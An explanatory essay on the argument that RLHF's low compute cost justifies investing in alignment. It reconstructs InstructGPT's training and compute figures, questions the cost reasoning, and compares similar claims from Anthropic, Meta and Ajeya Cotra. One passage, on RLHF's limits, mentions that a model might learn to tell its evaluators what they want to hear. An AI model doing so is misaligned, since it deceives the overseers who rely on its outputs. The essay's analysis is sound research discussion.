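# The low compute cost of RLHF as an argument for investing in alignment

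## How GPT-3 and InstructGPT were trained and compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later applied it to its language model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the resulting models, InstructGPT, which became the default on the company's API.

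The extra training that produced InstructGPT took little computing power compared with training GPT-3 itself. OpenAI's researchers concluded from this that investing in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, was at that point more cost-effective than investing in larger models. Their evidence comes from one set of experiments comparing the two families of models.

### Pretraining, parameters and compute

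A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage and by far the largest for GPT-3, the network predicts the next token in existing text. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

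In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models this way. The smallest had 125 million parameters, and the largest, which they named GPT-3, had 175 billion. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

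Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs, which grows with the size of the network and the amount of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The total for a large model has more than twenty digits, so researchers count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, used about 0.006 over five or six days of training on two graphics cards, by the estimate in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

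### Why a next-word predictor ignores requests

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text the way text on the web and in books tends to continue, not for following requests. The most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer.

OpenAI illustrated the difference between the models with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." In the published sample, GPT-3 returned similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described the same behavior in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune newsletter. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 tries to guess the pattern of text on a random webpage. More requests are a reasonable prediction, because a line like that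 on a web page could well be one item in a list of exercises, followed by another. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see.

GPT-3 does not always fail this way, and users can often get around the problem. Brown and colleagues had shown that the model performs many tasks much better when the prompt gives worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before the case to be solved. This technique, called few-shot prompting, does not change the model's parameters, but the user has to write the request as the start of a document whose natural continuation is the answer.

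### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe fine-tuning GPT-3 in three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each step needed prompts, most of which came from customers who had tried an early InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. A notice there told customers that the company might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Well over half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 96% were in English.

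The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the desired answers. Paid labelers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained to reproduce them token by token, much as in pretraining. The labelers also wrote nearly 90% of the prompts, because the project needed plain instructions to start from and customers of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom submitted any. The SFT models went through the examples 16 times. By the usual measure of prediction error, they began to overfit after the first pass, but the researchers continued because human ratings kept improving.

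In the second step the labelers judged answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts a labeler ranked between four and nine outputs, most of them from SFT models. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so the number of comparisons was far larger than the number of prompts. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs a labeler would prefer. It has the same architecture as GPT-3, except that the last layer gives a single score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The difference between two scores translates into a probability:

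P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices the labelers made. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs from a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model trained less stably and would have required much more compute in the third step.

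The third step was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). It used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The program draws a prompt, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The language model wrote 256,000 responses during the run, or about eight per prompt. The run started from a version of GPT-3 whose supervised training was lighter than that of the SFT models above, with two passes instead of 16 and some pretraining text mixed in.

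The score that PPO maximizes is the reward model's score less a deduction, the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie):

r(x, y) − β log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its response, q is the probability that the supervised model it started from assigns to the same response, and β, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 0.02. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so that it does not drift toward strange text that the reward model scores highly but no labeler would choose.

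Even with the penalty, PPO made the models worse at some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a variant, PPO-ptx, in which every update also includes some ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for each response. This recovers most of the lost performance because the model keeps training on the kind of text it learned from before fine-tuning. The researchers use "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models unless they say otherwise. The published measurements are of these research models, but customers received slightly different ones in January 2022, which OpenAI described as updated versions trained on the same human feedback by a similar method.

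### How the researchers compared the models

Ouyang and colleagues made each kind of model in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and had labelers compare the outputs. The test prompts came from customers with no prompts in the training data. Labelers rated each output from 1 to 7, then ranked all the outputs for a prompt from best to worst.

The main result for each model is its preference rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its output to that of a baseline model. The researchers chose the 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline, which performed near the middle of the models tested. A rate of 50% means that a model did as well as the baseline, and two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked by their rates against it.

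A comparison on these prompts could easily be unfair to GPT-3, since customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, which are mostly text to be continued. They also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix added to every prompt to put it into an instruction-following mode. To find a good prefix, two researchers each spent an hour with the model and submitted their best two attempts, and the one with the highest reward model score was used.

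About 40 contractors did the labeling, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. The same team supplied the training data and did the main evaluation, so InstructGPT might have just learned its judges' preferences. To check, the researchers hired a second group through the same two vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group's preferences were much the same. Within the original team, any two labelers agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons, which indicates how noisy a single judgment is.

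### What "aligned" meant

Ouyang and colleagues aimed to train models that act as the user intends. This included following explicit intentions, such as an instruction to write two paragraphs or fewer, and implicit ones, such as the wish not to be misled or insulted. In practice, they used a definition from earlier work, under which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

The researchers could only partly measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Labelers judged helpfulness, and their preference was the main metric throughout, but they had not written the customers' prompts and had to infer from the wording what each customer wanted. Honesty concerns whether a model's statements match its beliefs. The researchers had no way to observe those beliefs, so they checked whether the statements were true. For harm, they first asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs,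 but stopped because this took too much guessing about how someone might use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class or is inappropriate for a customer assistant.

The instructions to labelers also changed. Labelers were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model is aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they don't claim that this group is the right one.

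The argument for investing in alignment is based on two findings from this work. Labelers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI also reported that the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

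## The argument from low cost, and who made it

Ouyang and colleagues draw several lessons for alignment research from their work on InstructGPT, including that the cost of making a model more aligned is "modest relative to pretraining". Training the 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training the PPO-ptx model of the same size took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. RLHF also improved the models' helpfulness to users more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The researchers took these results to suggest that "increasing investments in alignment of existing language models" was then "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks.

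In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu drew on the March finding that RLHF takes little compute in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in fine-tuning aimed at alignment and hoped their work would inspire others in the industry to invest more in aligning large language models.

### The argument in steps

Neither text lays out the reasoning in full. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

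1. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on human feedback cost little compared with pretraining it.
2. The fine-tuning improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did.
3. What improved was the model's alignment.
4. The next unit of spending on alignment would buy about as much improvement as the spending so far.
5. So developers should spend more on alignment.

The claims about compute and improvement both come from measurements, but of different models. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model, while the hundredfold comparison is between the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This mismatch doesn't weaken the argument, since fine-tuning a smaller model takes less compute. More importantly, "improved" here means that labelers preferred the answers. A much larger model may also know more or solve harder problems, and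 comparing answers to customers' prompts reveals those abilities only when a prompt requires them.

Whether RLHF improved alignment depends on how alignment is defined. Ouyang and colleagues define it as acting as the user intends, and by that definition the claim is readily plausible, since GPT-3 so often ignored requests. The result supports the claim much less if alignment means safety. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they mostly follow the user's instruction even when doing so could cause real harm.

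The conclusion depends on a premise that neither text states, that the next unit of spending will also bring a good return. The published figures give the average return, or the total improvement relative to total spending. A decision to spend more depends on the marginal return, or the improvement from the next unit of spending. If a developer's first million dollars brings a large gain and the second million brings nothing, the average still looks good even though the second million was wasted. The image of low-hanging fruit fits this pattern, since such fruit is easy to pick but runs out. OpenAI's suggestion that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had also gives some reason to expect returns to fall, because a stock of existing abilities can be exhausted.

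The InstructGPT results offer a little evidence on the marginal return on alignment compute. The reinforcement learning run took about twelve times as much compute as the supervised run, and Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the supervised baseline 73% of the time. The additional compute, along with the comparisons that trained the reward model, therefore produced a clear improvement. The results don't show how much a further increase would help.

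*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a more directly relevant experiment from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score well on one reward model and checked the outputs with the other. The two agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, which means that some of the apparent progress was no longer real. Although additional compute spent on the same feedback was bringing smaller gains, new feedback still helped. When the researchers collected comparisons from their latest models and retrained roughly every week, crowdworkers rated the results as significantly better.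 The return on further spending therefore depends partly on whether it goes to computers or to people, which a ratio of compute costs doesn't capture.

### What changed between March and August 2022

The two OpenAI texts differ in what they claim and in how they limit it.

| | Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | OpenAI's post, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "right now" | "right now" |
| Strength | the results "suggest" it | the results "show" it |
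| Tasks | at least those of OpenAI's customers | no limit given |
| Alternative use of the money | training larger models | none named |
| Human labor | part of the cost, without a figure | about 20,000 hours of feedback |
| Who should invest more | not specified | others in the industry |

The later post keeps the limit in time, so it does not present the finding as permanent, but it drops the tentative verb and the restriction to customers' tasks. That restriction mattered because most of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where much of an answer's value lies in doing what the person wanted. A model's advantage on such requests may not carry over to proving theorems or finding errors in a large program.

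The August version claims less in another respect. Leike, Schulman and Wu say that alignment work can bring gains for little compute, which can be true even if investing in larger models is equally worthwhile. Only the March paper ranks alignment above larger models, so an argument for moving money from scaling to alignment has to rely on that paper, which has more qualifications.

In the August post, Leike, Schulman and Wu also say that they do not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. RLHF assumes that people can judge a model's output accurately. That assumption weakens as tasks get harder, and a model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The models on OpenAI's API were an easier case, because people could check most of the work and the models were no smarter than the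 people checking it.

They wanted to perfect RLHF anyway, since the methods they had in mind for stronger systems build on it. Their main direction was to train models that help people evaluate other models. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The post names robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as two areas where OpenAI itself was investing too little. It gives no cost figure for any of this work. Both the figure of under 2% and the phrase "low-hanging fruit" refer only to fine-tuning.

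### Three conclusions that the same numbers are used for

A reader can take three different recommendations from this evidence, and they need different premises.

The most modest version of the argument is that a firm should fine-tune the model it has before paying for a larger one. This depends only on the claims about cost and gain. It does not matter whether the gain counts as alignment, because a firm that sells access to a model profits from better answers either way. Whether later spending would do as well also matters little, since the firm is deciding about one known procedure. The InstructGPT results support this advice well for a firm with customers like OpenAI's in 2022. But the advice only covers which to do first, so a firm that follows it can still train a larger model later and fine-tune that one too.

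Besides the lesson about cost-effectiveness, Ouyang and colleagues draw a separate one about competition between developers. An alignment tax is the performance lost, or the extra work or time needed, when a developer aligns a model. They write, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and worry that a high tax would give developers of future, highly capable systems a reason to leave them unaligned. They base this lesson on performance on standard tests. After they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, their model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but still did worse on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. They call the results good news for RLHF as a low-tax technique, which seems fair for the models they tested.

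A low alignment tax is a reason to expect firms to use a technique, but a weak reason to spend more on research into it. If a method pays for itself, firms will adopt it without urging, and a funder who cares about safety may do more good by supporting work that nobody profits from. A technique with a low tax can also do little for alignment.

The broadest conclusion is that alignment research in general has high returns, including work on interpretability, robustness and the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. One success that took little compute is weak support for that, since each of these lines of work has its own costs and its own chances of failing. RLHF is also an unrepresentative example, because it was the method that had worked well enough to become a product. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that improving the alignment of current systems gives them quick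 feedback on what works but does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The hope in the August post falls between the narrow advice and the broad claim, because it is about investment in aligning large language models.

### Who else argued this way

Anthropic, Meta and a researcher at a grantmaking organization made related claims between 2021 and 2023. People could cite any of these claims in support of OpenAI's argument, but each overlaps with only part of it.

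In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made the most similar claim about the size of the gain. They conclude that RLHF does far more to make a model helpful and harmless than an increase in size alone, and they say this agrees with Ouyang and colleagues and other recent work. Crowdworkers talked with their models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, and chose between pairs of replies. Bai and colleagues base their case on the gain and on how little the training reduced performance, and they do not argue from the cost of the compute.

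Bai and colleagues also found that the effect of RLHF on ability depended on model size, which complicates the comparison between a small aligned model and a large unaligned one. After RLHF, their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on standard tests without worked examples, and about as well with them. Models below about 10 billion parameters got worse. The InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 had 1.3 billion, so people may well prefer the answers of a model that small even though the training has reduced some of its abilities. OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to try to prevent this, which Anthropic did not do. Bai and colleagues add that researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to draw the right conclusion about this effect. If so, it makes little sense to treat alignment and scale as competing for the same budget, since the training works best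 on larger models and researchers use those models to find out whether it works.

At Anthropic, the claim of a low tax dates back to December 2021, before OpenAI had published its results. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested prompting, which is even simpler than fine-tuning. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, 4,600 words in all, and put them before each request. The models then did better on about 200 test questions about helpful, honest and harmless behavior. On programming tests, the prompt lowered small models' scores but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that prompting imposes a negligible tax on large models, but caution that more intensive methods might impose a larger one.

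Askell and colleagues do not make the argument from low cost. They describe human feedback as "complex and potentially costly", which was one of their reasons for trying simpler methods. Their argument for more resources is that repeated failure to align current models would be a persuasive reason to put more and more resources into alignment and to be more cautious about building larger models. They also list, as a risk of their own work, that people might treat progress as proof that alignment needs no further attention.

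Cheap success and persistent failure can both be reasons to spend more, because success is evidence about what a dollar buys and failure is evidence about how much work remains. A good result from RLHF can therefore support either a larger or a smaller budget, and someone who cites it for higher spending has to show that plenty of useful work is left at a similar price.

Ajeya Cotra had made an explicit case for expanding this kind of work even earlier, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra started from the gap between what GPT-3 seemed able to do and what people could get it to do. For example, GPT-3 had learned a lot about illnesses and remedies but tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra proposed that researchers fine-tune existing models to close such gaps, and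 said that making the model larger "doesn't count". This distinction is close to OpenAI's contrast between aligning and scaling.

Cotra's main reason is different, which is to practice supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A footnote mentions that fine-tuning is orders of magnitude cheaper than training from scratch, but only to point out that more researchers can afford it. In the exercise Cotra calls sandwiching, researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group train it to the standard of the more capable one. Ordinary RLHF, in which labelers judge answers they can assess themselves, is at most a first step toward that.

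Cotra thought that such work could take up a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%, and estimated that total spending on AI was about a hundred times spending on this work. She also considers the objection that companies will pay for it anyway because useful models sell. She replies that commercial projects mostly build specific applications or scale up general models, and have little reason to go beyond what human evaluators can judge. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default within a year, which suggests that the objection is right about ordinary RLHF. This is much weaker evidence about sandwiching, where the commercial reward is further off.

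In July 2023, Meta's *Llama 2* reported that reinforcement learning proved "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". Unlike OpenAI's argument, this compares reinforcement learning with supervised annotation, in which people write example answers for the model. Many of Meta's researchers had initially preferred written answers because each one gives the model more to learn from than a single choice between two outputs. They changed their minds because annotators' writing varies in quality, and a model trained on it learns from the bad answers as well as the good and can't surpass the best writer. Annotators are more consistent when they compare two outputs. The finding helps a developer decide how to divide a fine-tuning budget, but it has no bearing on whether to increase that budget at the expense of larger models.

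## Working out the compute ratio

The claim that RLHF takes little compute depends on three figures from Ouyang and colleagues. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while training the largest supervised model took 4.9 and the largest PPO-ptx model took 60. Supervised fine-tuning thus took 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and the PPO-ptx run took 1.65%, or about one part in 61. Together they took 1.8%, so OpenAI's "under 2%" is correct even if both are counted.

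Each figure covers a single final run and excludes experimental runs and labor. The paper doesn't break down the totals, but its appendix lists each run's settings, including the number of examples, the number of passes and the maximum text length, which are enough to rebuild both totals and estimate how the compute was used. The estimate below suggests that most of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to training again on GPT-3's old training text, and only a small part to learning from human feedback.

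### The counting rule

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated. A model that only reads or writes text, without adjusting its parameters, takes two:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

reading or writing compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

If a model trains on the same text several times, the text counts each time. The research organization Epoch AI accounts for this in its version of the rule by multiplying by the number of passes through the data.

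The rule leaves out some of the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the text. Brown and colleagues, who make the same simplification, say that attention typically uses less than 10% of the total. Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same network and the same maximum length of 2,048 tokens, so the omission lowers both counts by a similar proportion and affects their ratio even less.

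The rule also counts theoretical operations rather than measuring processor time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it to report pretraining compute so that differences in implementation do not affect the comparison.

GPT-3's compute figure comes from this rule. Multiplying six operations per parameter per token by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Using the same rule for fine-tuning therefore makes the two figures comparable.

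### The supervised run

The supervised training set had 12,725 prompts with answers, and the model was trained on them for 16 epochs. If each example fills the 2,048-token window, the run processed 417 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this comes to 5.1 petaflop/s-days, close to the reported 4.9.

The match is informative because the real examples were much shorter than the window. Prompts averaged 408 tokens and the labelers' answers a little over 40. Counting only that text gives 1.1 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of the reported figure. OpenAI's number therefore probably includes padding, the blank tokens that fill a short example up to the length of the window. Either the program processed the padding or the researchers assumed full windows in their calculation. Assuming full windows is also a reasonable starting point for the larger run.

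### The reinforcement learning run

In the reinforcement learning stage, the 175-billion-parameter model takes two operations per parameter to generate each token of a response. A frozen copy of the starting model takes another two to compute the KL penalty, and the PPO update takes six, for a total of ten operations per parameter per token.

The model wrote 256,000 responses. The researchers limited prompts and responses to about 1,000 tokens each, so each pair fit in a 2,048-token window. That makes at most 524 million tokens, and the three steps together come to 10.6 petaflop/s-days.

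Two smaller networks, the reward model and the value function, also take part. The value function estimates how much reward an incomplete response will earn, so that PPO can tell which choices did better than expected. The two networks have 6 billion parameters each and together add only 0.4.

Finally, PPO-ptx replays eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining text for each response, or about 2 million in total. In GPT-3's pretraining, Brown and colleagues always used sequences of the full 2,048 tokens, joining short documents to fill them. If the replayed examples were also this long, they contained 4.2 billion tokens, and training on them took 50.9 petaflop/s-days.

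The sum is 61.9 petaflop/s-days, about 3% above the reported 60. Roughly five sixths of it goes to processing replayed pretraining text. The light supervised training before PPO would add about 0.7, and training the reward model would add at most 0.3.

The figure for the three PPO steps is an upper limit, since prompts in this stage averaged only 166 tokens. Even if every response had run to 1,000 tokens, counting only real text would lower it to about 6, and the replayed text would then make up almost 90% of the total. The figure for the replayed text is less certain because it assumes full sequences. But by this counting rule, everything else in the run can account for only about 11 of the reported 60, and the replayed text is the only item in the recipe large enough to account for the other 49.

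### What the extra compute bought

The replayed text improved results on standard tests, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it did not change labelers' preferences much. By the same estimate, PPO without the replayed text would have taken about 11 petaflop/s-days, or 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

A developer who cared only about labelers' preferences could thus have done RLHF with 0.3% of the pretraining compute. Most of the rest of the compute used for RLHF went to reducing the alignment tax. This replaced much of the performance loss with extra compute, which was still small compared with pretraining.

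The breakdown also changes how the two fine-tuning runs compare. According to the reported figures, the PPO-ptx run used twelve times as much compute as the supervised one. Without the replayed text, reinforcement learning used only about twice as much. The preference gain over the supervised model is therefore weak evidence of what a twelvefold increase in alignment compute would achieve, because most of the extra compute went to the replayed text, which served another purpose.

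A single total can hide differences in how compute is used. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) argue that researchers should break down reinforcement learning compute into writing responses, updating the model and running the reward model. They trained models to solve mathematics problems under roughly fixed budgets. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on updates when simple rules scored the answers. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them, that share was about 44%, and part of the budget went to running the reward model. Their breakdown has no separate entry for replayed pretraining text, which was by far the largest item in InstructGPT.

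### Why the ratio came out under 2%

The size of the model has almost no effect on the ratio. Leaving aside the small reward model and value function, each response token takes 10 operations per parameter, plus 6 for each of the eight pretraining tokens that go with it:

RLHF compute ÷ pretraining compute ≈ (10 + 6 × 8) × 0.524 billion ÷ (6 × 300 billion) ≈ 1.7%

The number of parameters would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the amount of text in each stage. "Under 2%" means that the fine-tuning run was short compared with GPT-3's pretraining. A developer who lengthens only one stage will get a different ratio.

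The same token count is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. The run processed at most 4.7 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the 300 billion processed in pretraining. Almost 90% of the fine-tuning tokens came from GPT-3's pretraining dataset.

The ratio also depended on how much pretraining text the researchers replayed during RLHF. With four pretraining examples per response, the model's prediction error on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary experiments, but training took a few times as long. The researchers chose eight as a compromise between training speed and performance on the pretraining text. Using 32 on the 175-billion-parameter model may have produced a better model, but it would have brought the run to about 214 petaflop/s-days, or 5.9% of pretraining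 compute, well over 2%.

Using a 6-billion-parameter reward model also kept the compute low. With a reward model and a value function of 175 billion parameters each, the run would have taken about 72 petaflop/s-days, or 2.0% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Training the larger reward model could have added another 7 petaflop/s-days. In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that the smaller reward model led to equally strong models.

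"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives some reason not to run PPO for longer. It found no benefit in going beyond 256,000 responses on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, though it leaves open whether a larger model or more varied prompts would change that. Doubling the length of the run lowered performance on two reading-comprehension tests to slightly below GPT-3's. Doubling the run would have raised the compute ratio to about 3.4%, with no gain found at the smaller size.

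### Operations and training time

Ouyang and colleagues report in the appendix that using eight pretraining examples per response doubled the training time. This seems to conflict with the breakdown above, which implies that it should have multiplied the operations on the largest model by 5.6.

They most likely measured the time on a smaller model, since the experiments they describe next used the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The reward model and value function had 6 billion parameters regardless of the language model's size, so most of the compute in plain PPO went to them when the language model had only 1.3 billion. At that size, adding the replayed text raises the total from about 0.48 to 0.87 petaflop/s-days, a factor of 1.8, which is close to the reported doubling.

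Operations and time can also differ because a model writes a response one token at a time, which tends to leave much of a processor's capacity idle. Training on existing text is far more efficient because the processor can work on the tokens in parallel. Replayed text therefore probably took a smaller share of the time than of the operations, and RLHF as a whole probably took more than 1.65% of the processor time that pretraining did. How much more depends on the hardware and software, which the counting rule doesn't account for.

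### Two headline numbers from two models

In its August 2022 post, OpenAI put the hundredfold difference in size and the figure of under 2% in one sentence, but the size difference applies to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the 2% figure fits the 175-billion-parameter one. The same method gives the cost at all three sizes, shown in the table below in petaflop/s-days. The pretraining figures come from Brown and colleagues, and the rest are estimates. The table assumes that OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model is the one Brown and colleagues list at 6.7 billion.

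| | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 27.5 | 139 | 3,640 |
| Writing, KL penalty and PPO update | 0.08 | 0.40 | 10.6 |
| Reward model and value function | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Replayed pretraining text | 0.38 | 1.9 | 50.9 |
| Whole RLHF run | 0.87 | 2.7 | 61.9 |
| RLHF run as a share of the model's own pretraining | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

RLHF for the small model took less than 1 petaflop/s-day, or about 0.02% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that GPT-3's pretraining took. The small model's pretraining and RLHF together took about 28 petaflop/s-days, or 0.8% of GPT-3's figure. OpenAI could have published the stronger claim that labelers preferred the small model to GPT-3 even though its entire training used less than a hundredth of the compute.

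The small model, however, exceeded the 2% figure. Its RLHF run used about 3% as much compute as its own pretraining, because its reward model and value function were several times larger than the model itself.

The small model's total also depends on whether it includes pretraining the reward model. OpenAI built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that it had already pretrained, using about 139 petaflop/s-days. A developer who started with nothing and followed the same recipe would have to pretrain that model too. The total would then be about 168 petaflop/s-days, most of it for a model that customers never use. That is six times the compute for the small model alone, but still only 4.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

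The relevant figure depends on the decision. For a firm deciding whether to fine-tune a 175-billion-parameter model it already has, it is the reported 60 petaflop/s-days. A firm with no model yet, choosing between a small aligned model and a large unaligned one, should compare 168 petaflop/s-days with 3,640, or 28 with 3,640 if it can get a suitable reward model elsewhere.

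## Costs that the compute figure leaves out

The full cost of InstructGPT includes labor and experiments as well as the final training runs. Alongside the compute figure of under 2%, OpenAI reports "about 20,000 hours of human feedback", but in its post it gives no figures for researchers' salaries, software, exploratory runs or evaluation. Jan Leike later guessed that the total was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, which is several times the compute share.

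### The labelers' time

If about 40 contractors split the 20,000 hours evenly, each worked 500 hours, or about three months full-time. They wrote or ranked answers to about 46,000 training prompts, so each prompt took 26 minutes on average if all the hours went into training data. The real average was probably lower, since the same people also did the main evaluation.

InstructGPT's labeling was slow compared with ordinary crowdsourcing. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a median of $21 an hour to choose the better of two answers. Comparisons for 10,000 instructions cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, and each took less than a minute. InstructGPT's labelers had harder tasks, such as writing whole answers or ranking up to nine of them. To save money, the InstructGPT researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison, which made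 it harder to see where labelers disagreed.

For a small model, labels can cost far more than compute. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, and most of their methods took under two hours on eight GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, such a run cost less than $32, about a hundredth of the price of the labels. Paying people to evaluate one finished model cost another $242.

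### Leike's three alignment taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post written after ChatGPT came out, Leike divides the extra costs of aligning a model into performance, development and time to deployment.

A model has a performance tax on a task if it does worse than it did before alignment. Leike proposes measuring the tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs at inference time to match its earlier performance. If the model has to write two answers to every request and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but his definition implies 30%, because the model still writes one answer for each of the other tasks and so averages 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 answers.

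Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch. But the tax can also be negative, as it was for InstructGPT, which most of OpenAI's customers preferred to a base model of similar size. A high tax may be acceptable when nobody is competing for customers. In Leike's example, AI systems do alignment research that would take 1% of a new model's development cost without a tax, and a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

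The development tax covers researchers' time, software for RLHF, compute, and hiring, managing and paying labelers. Leike puts it at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He was well placed to judge, but he calls the figure a "pretty rough" guess and gives no breakdown. His range is about three to eleven times the 1.8% for the two final fine-tuning runs. The difference in money is larger still, because his percentages are of GPT-3's whole development cost, which was higher than the cost of its final training run.

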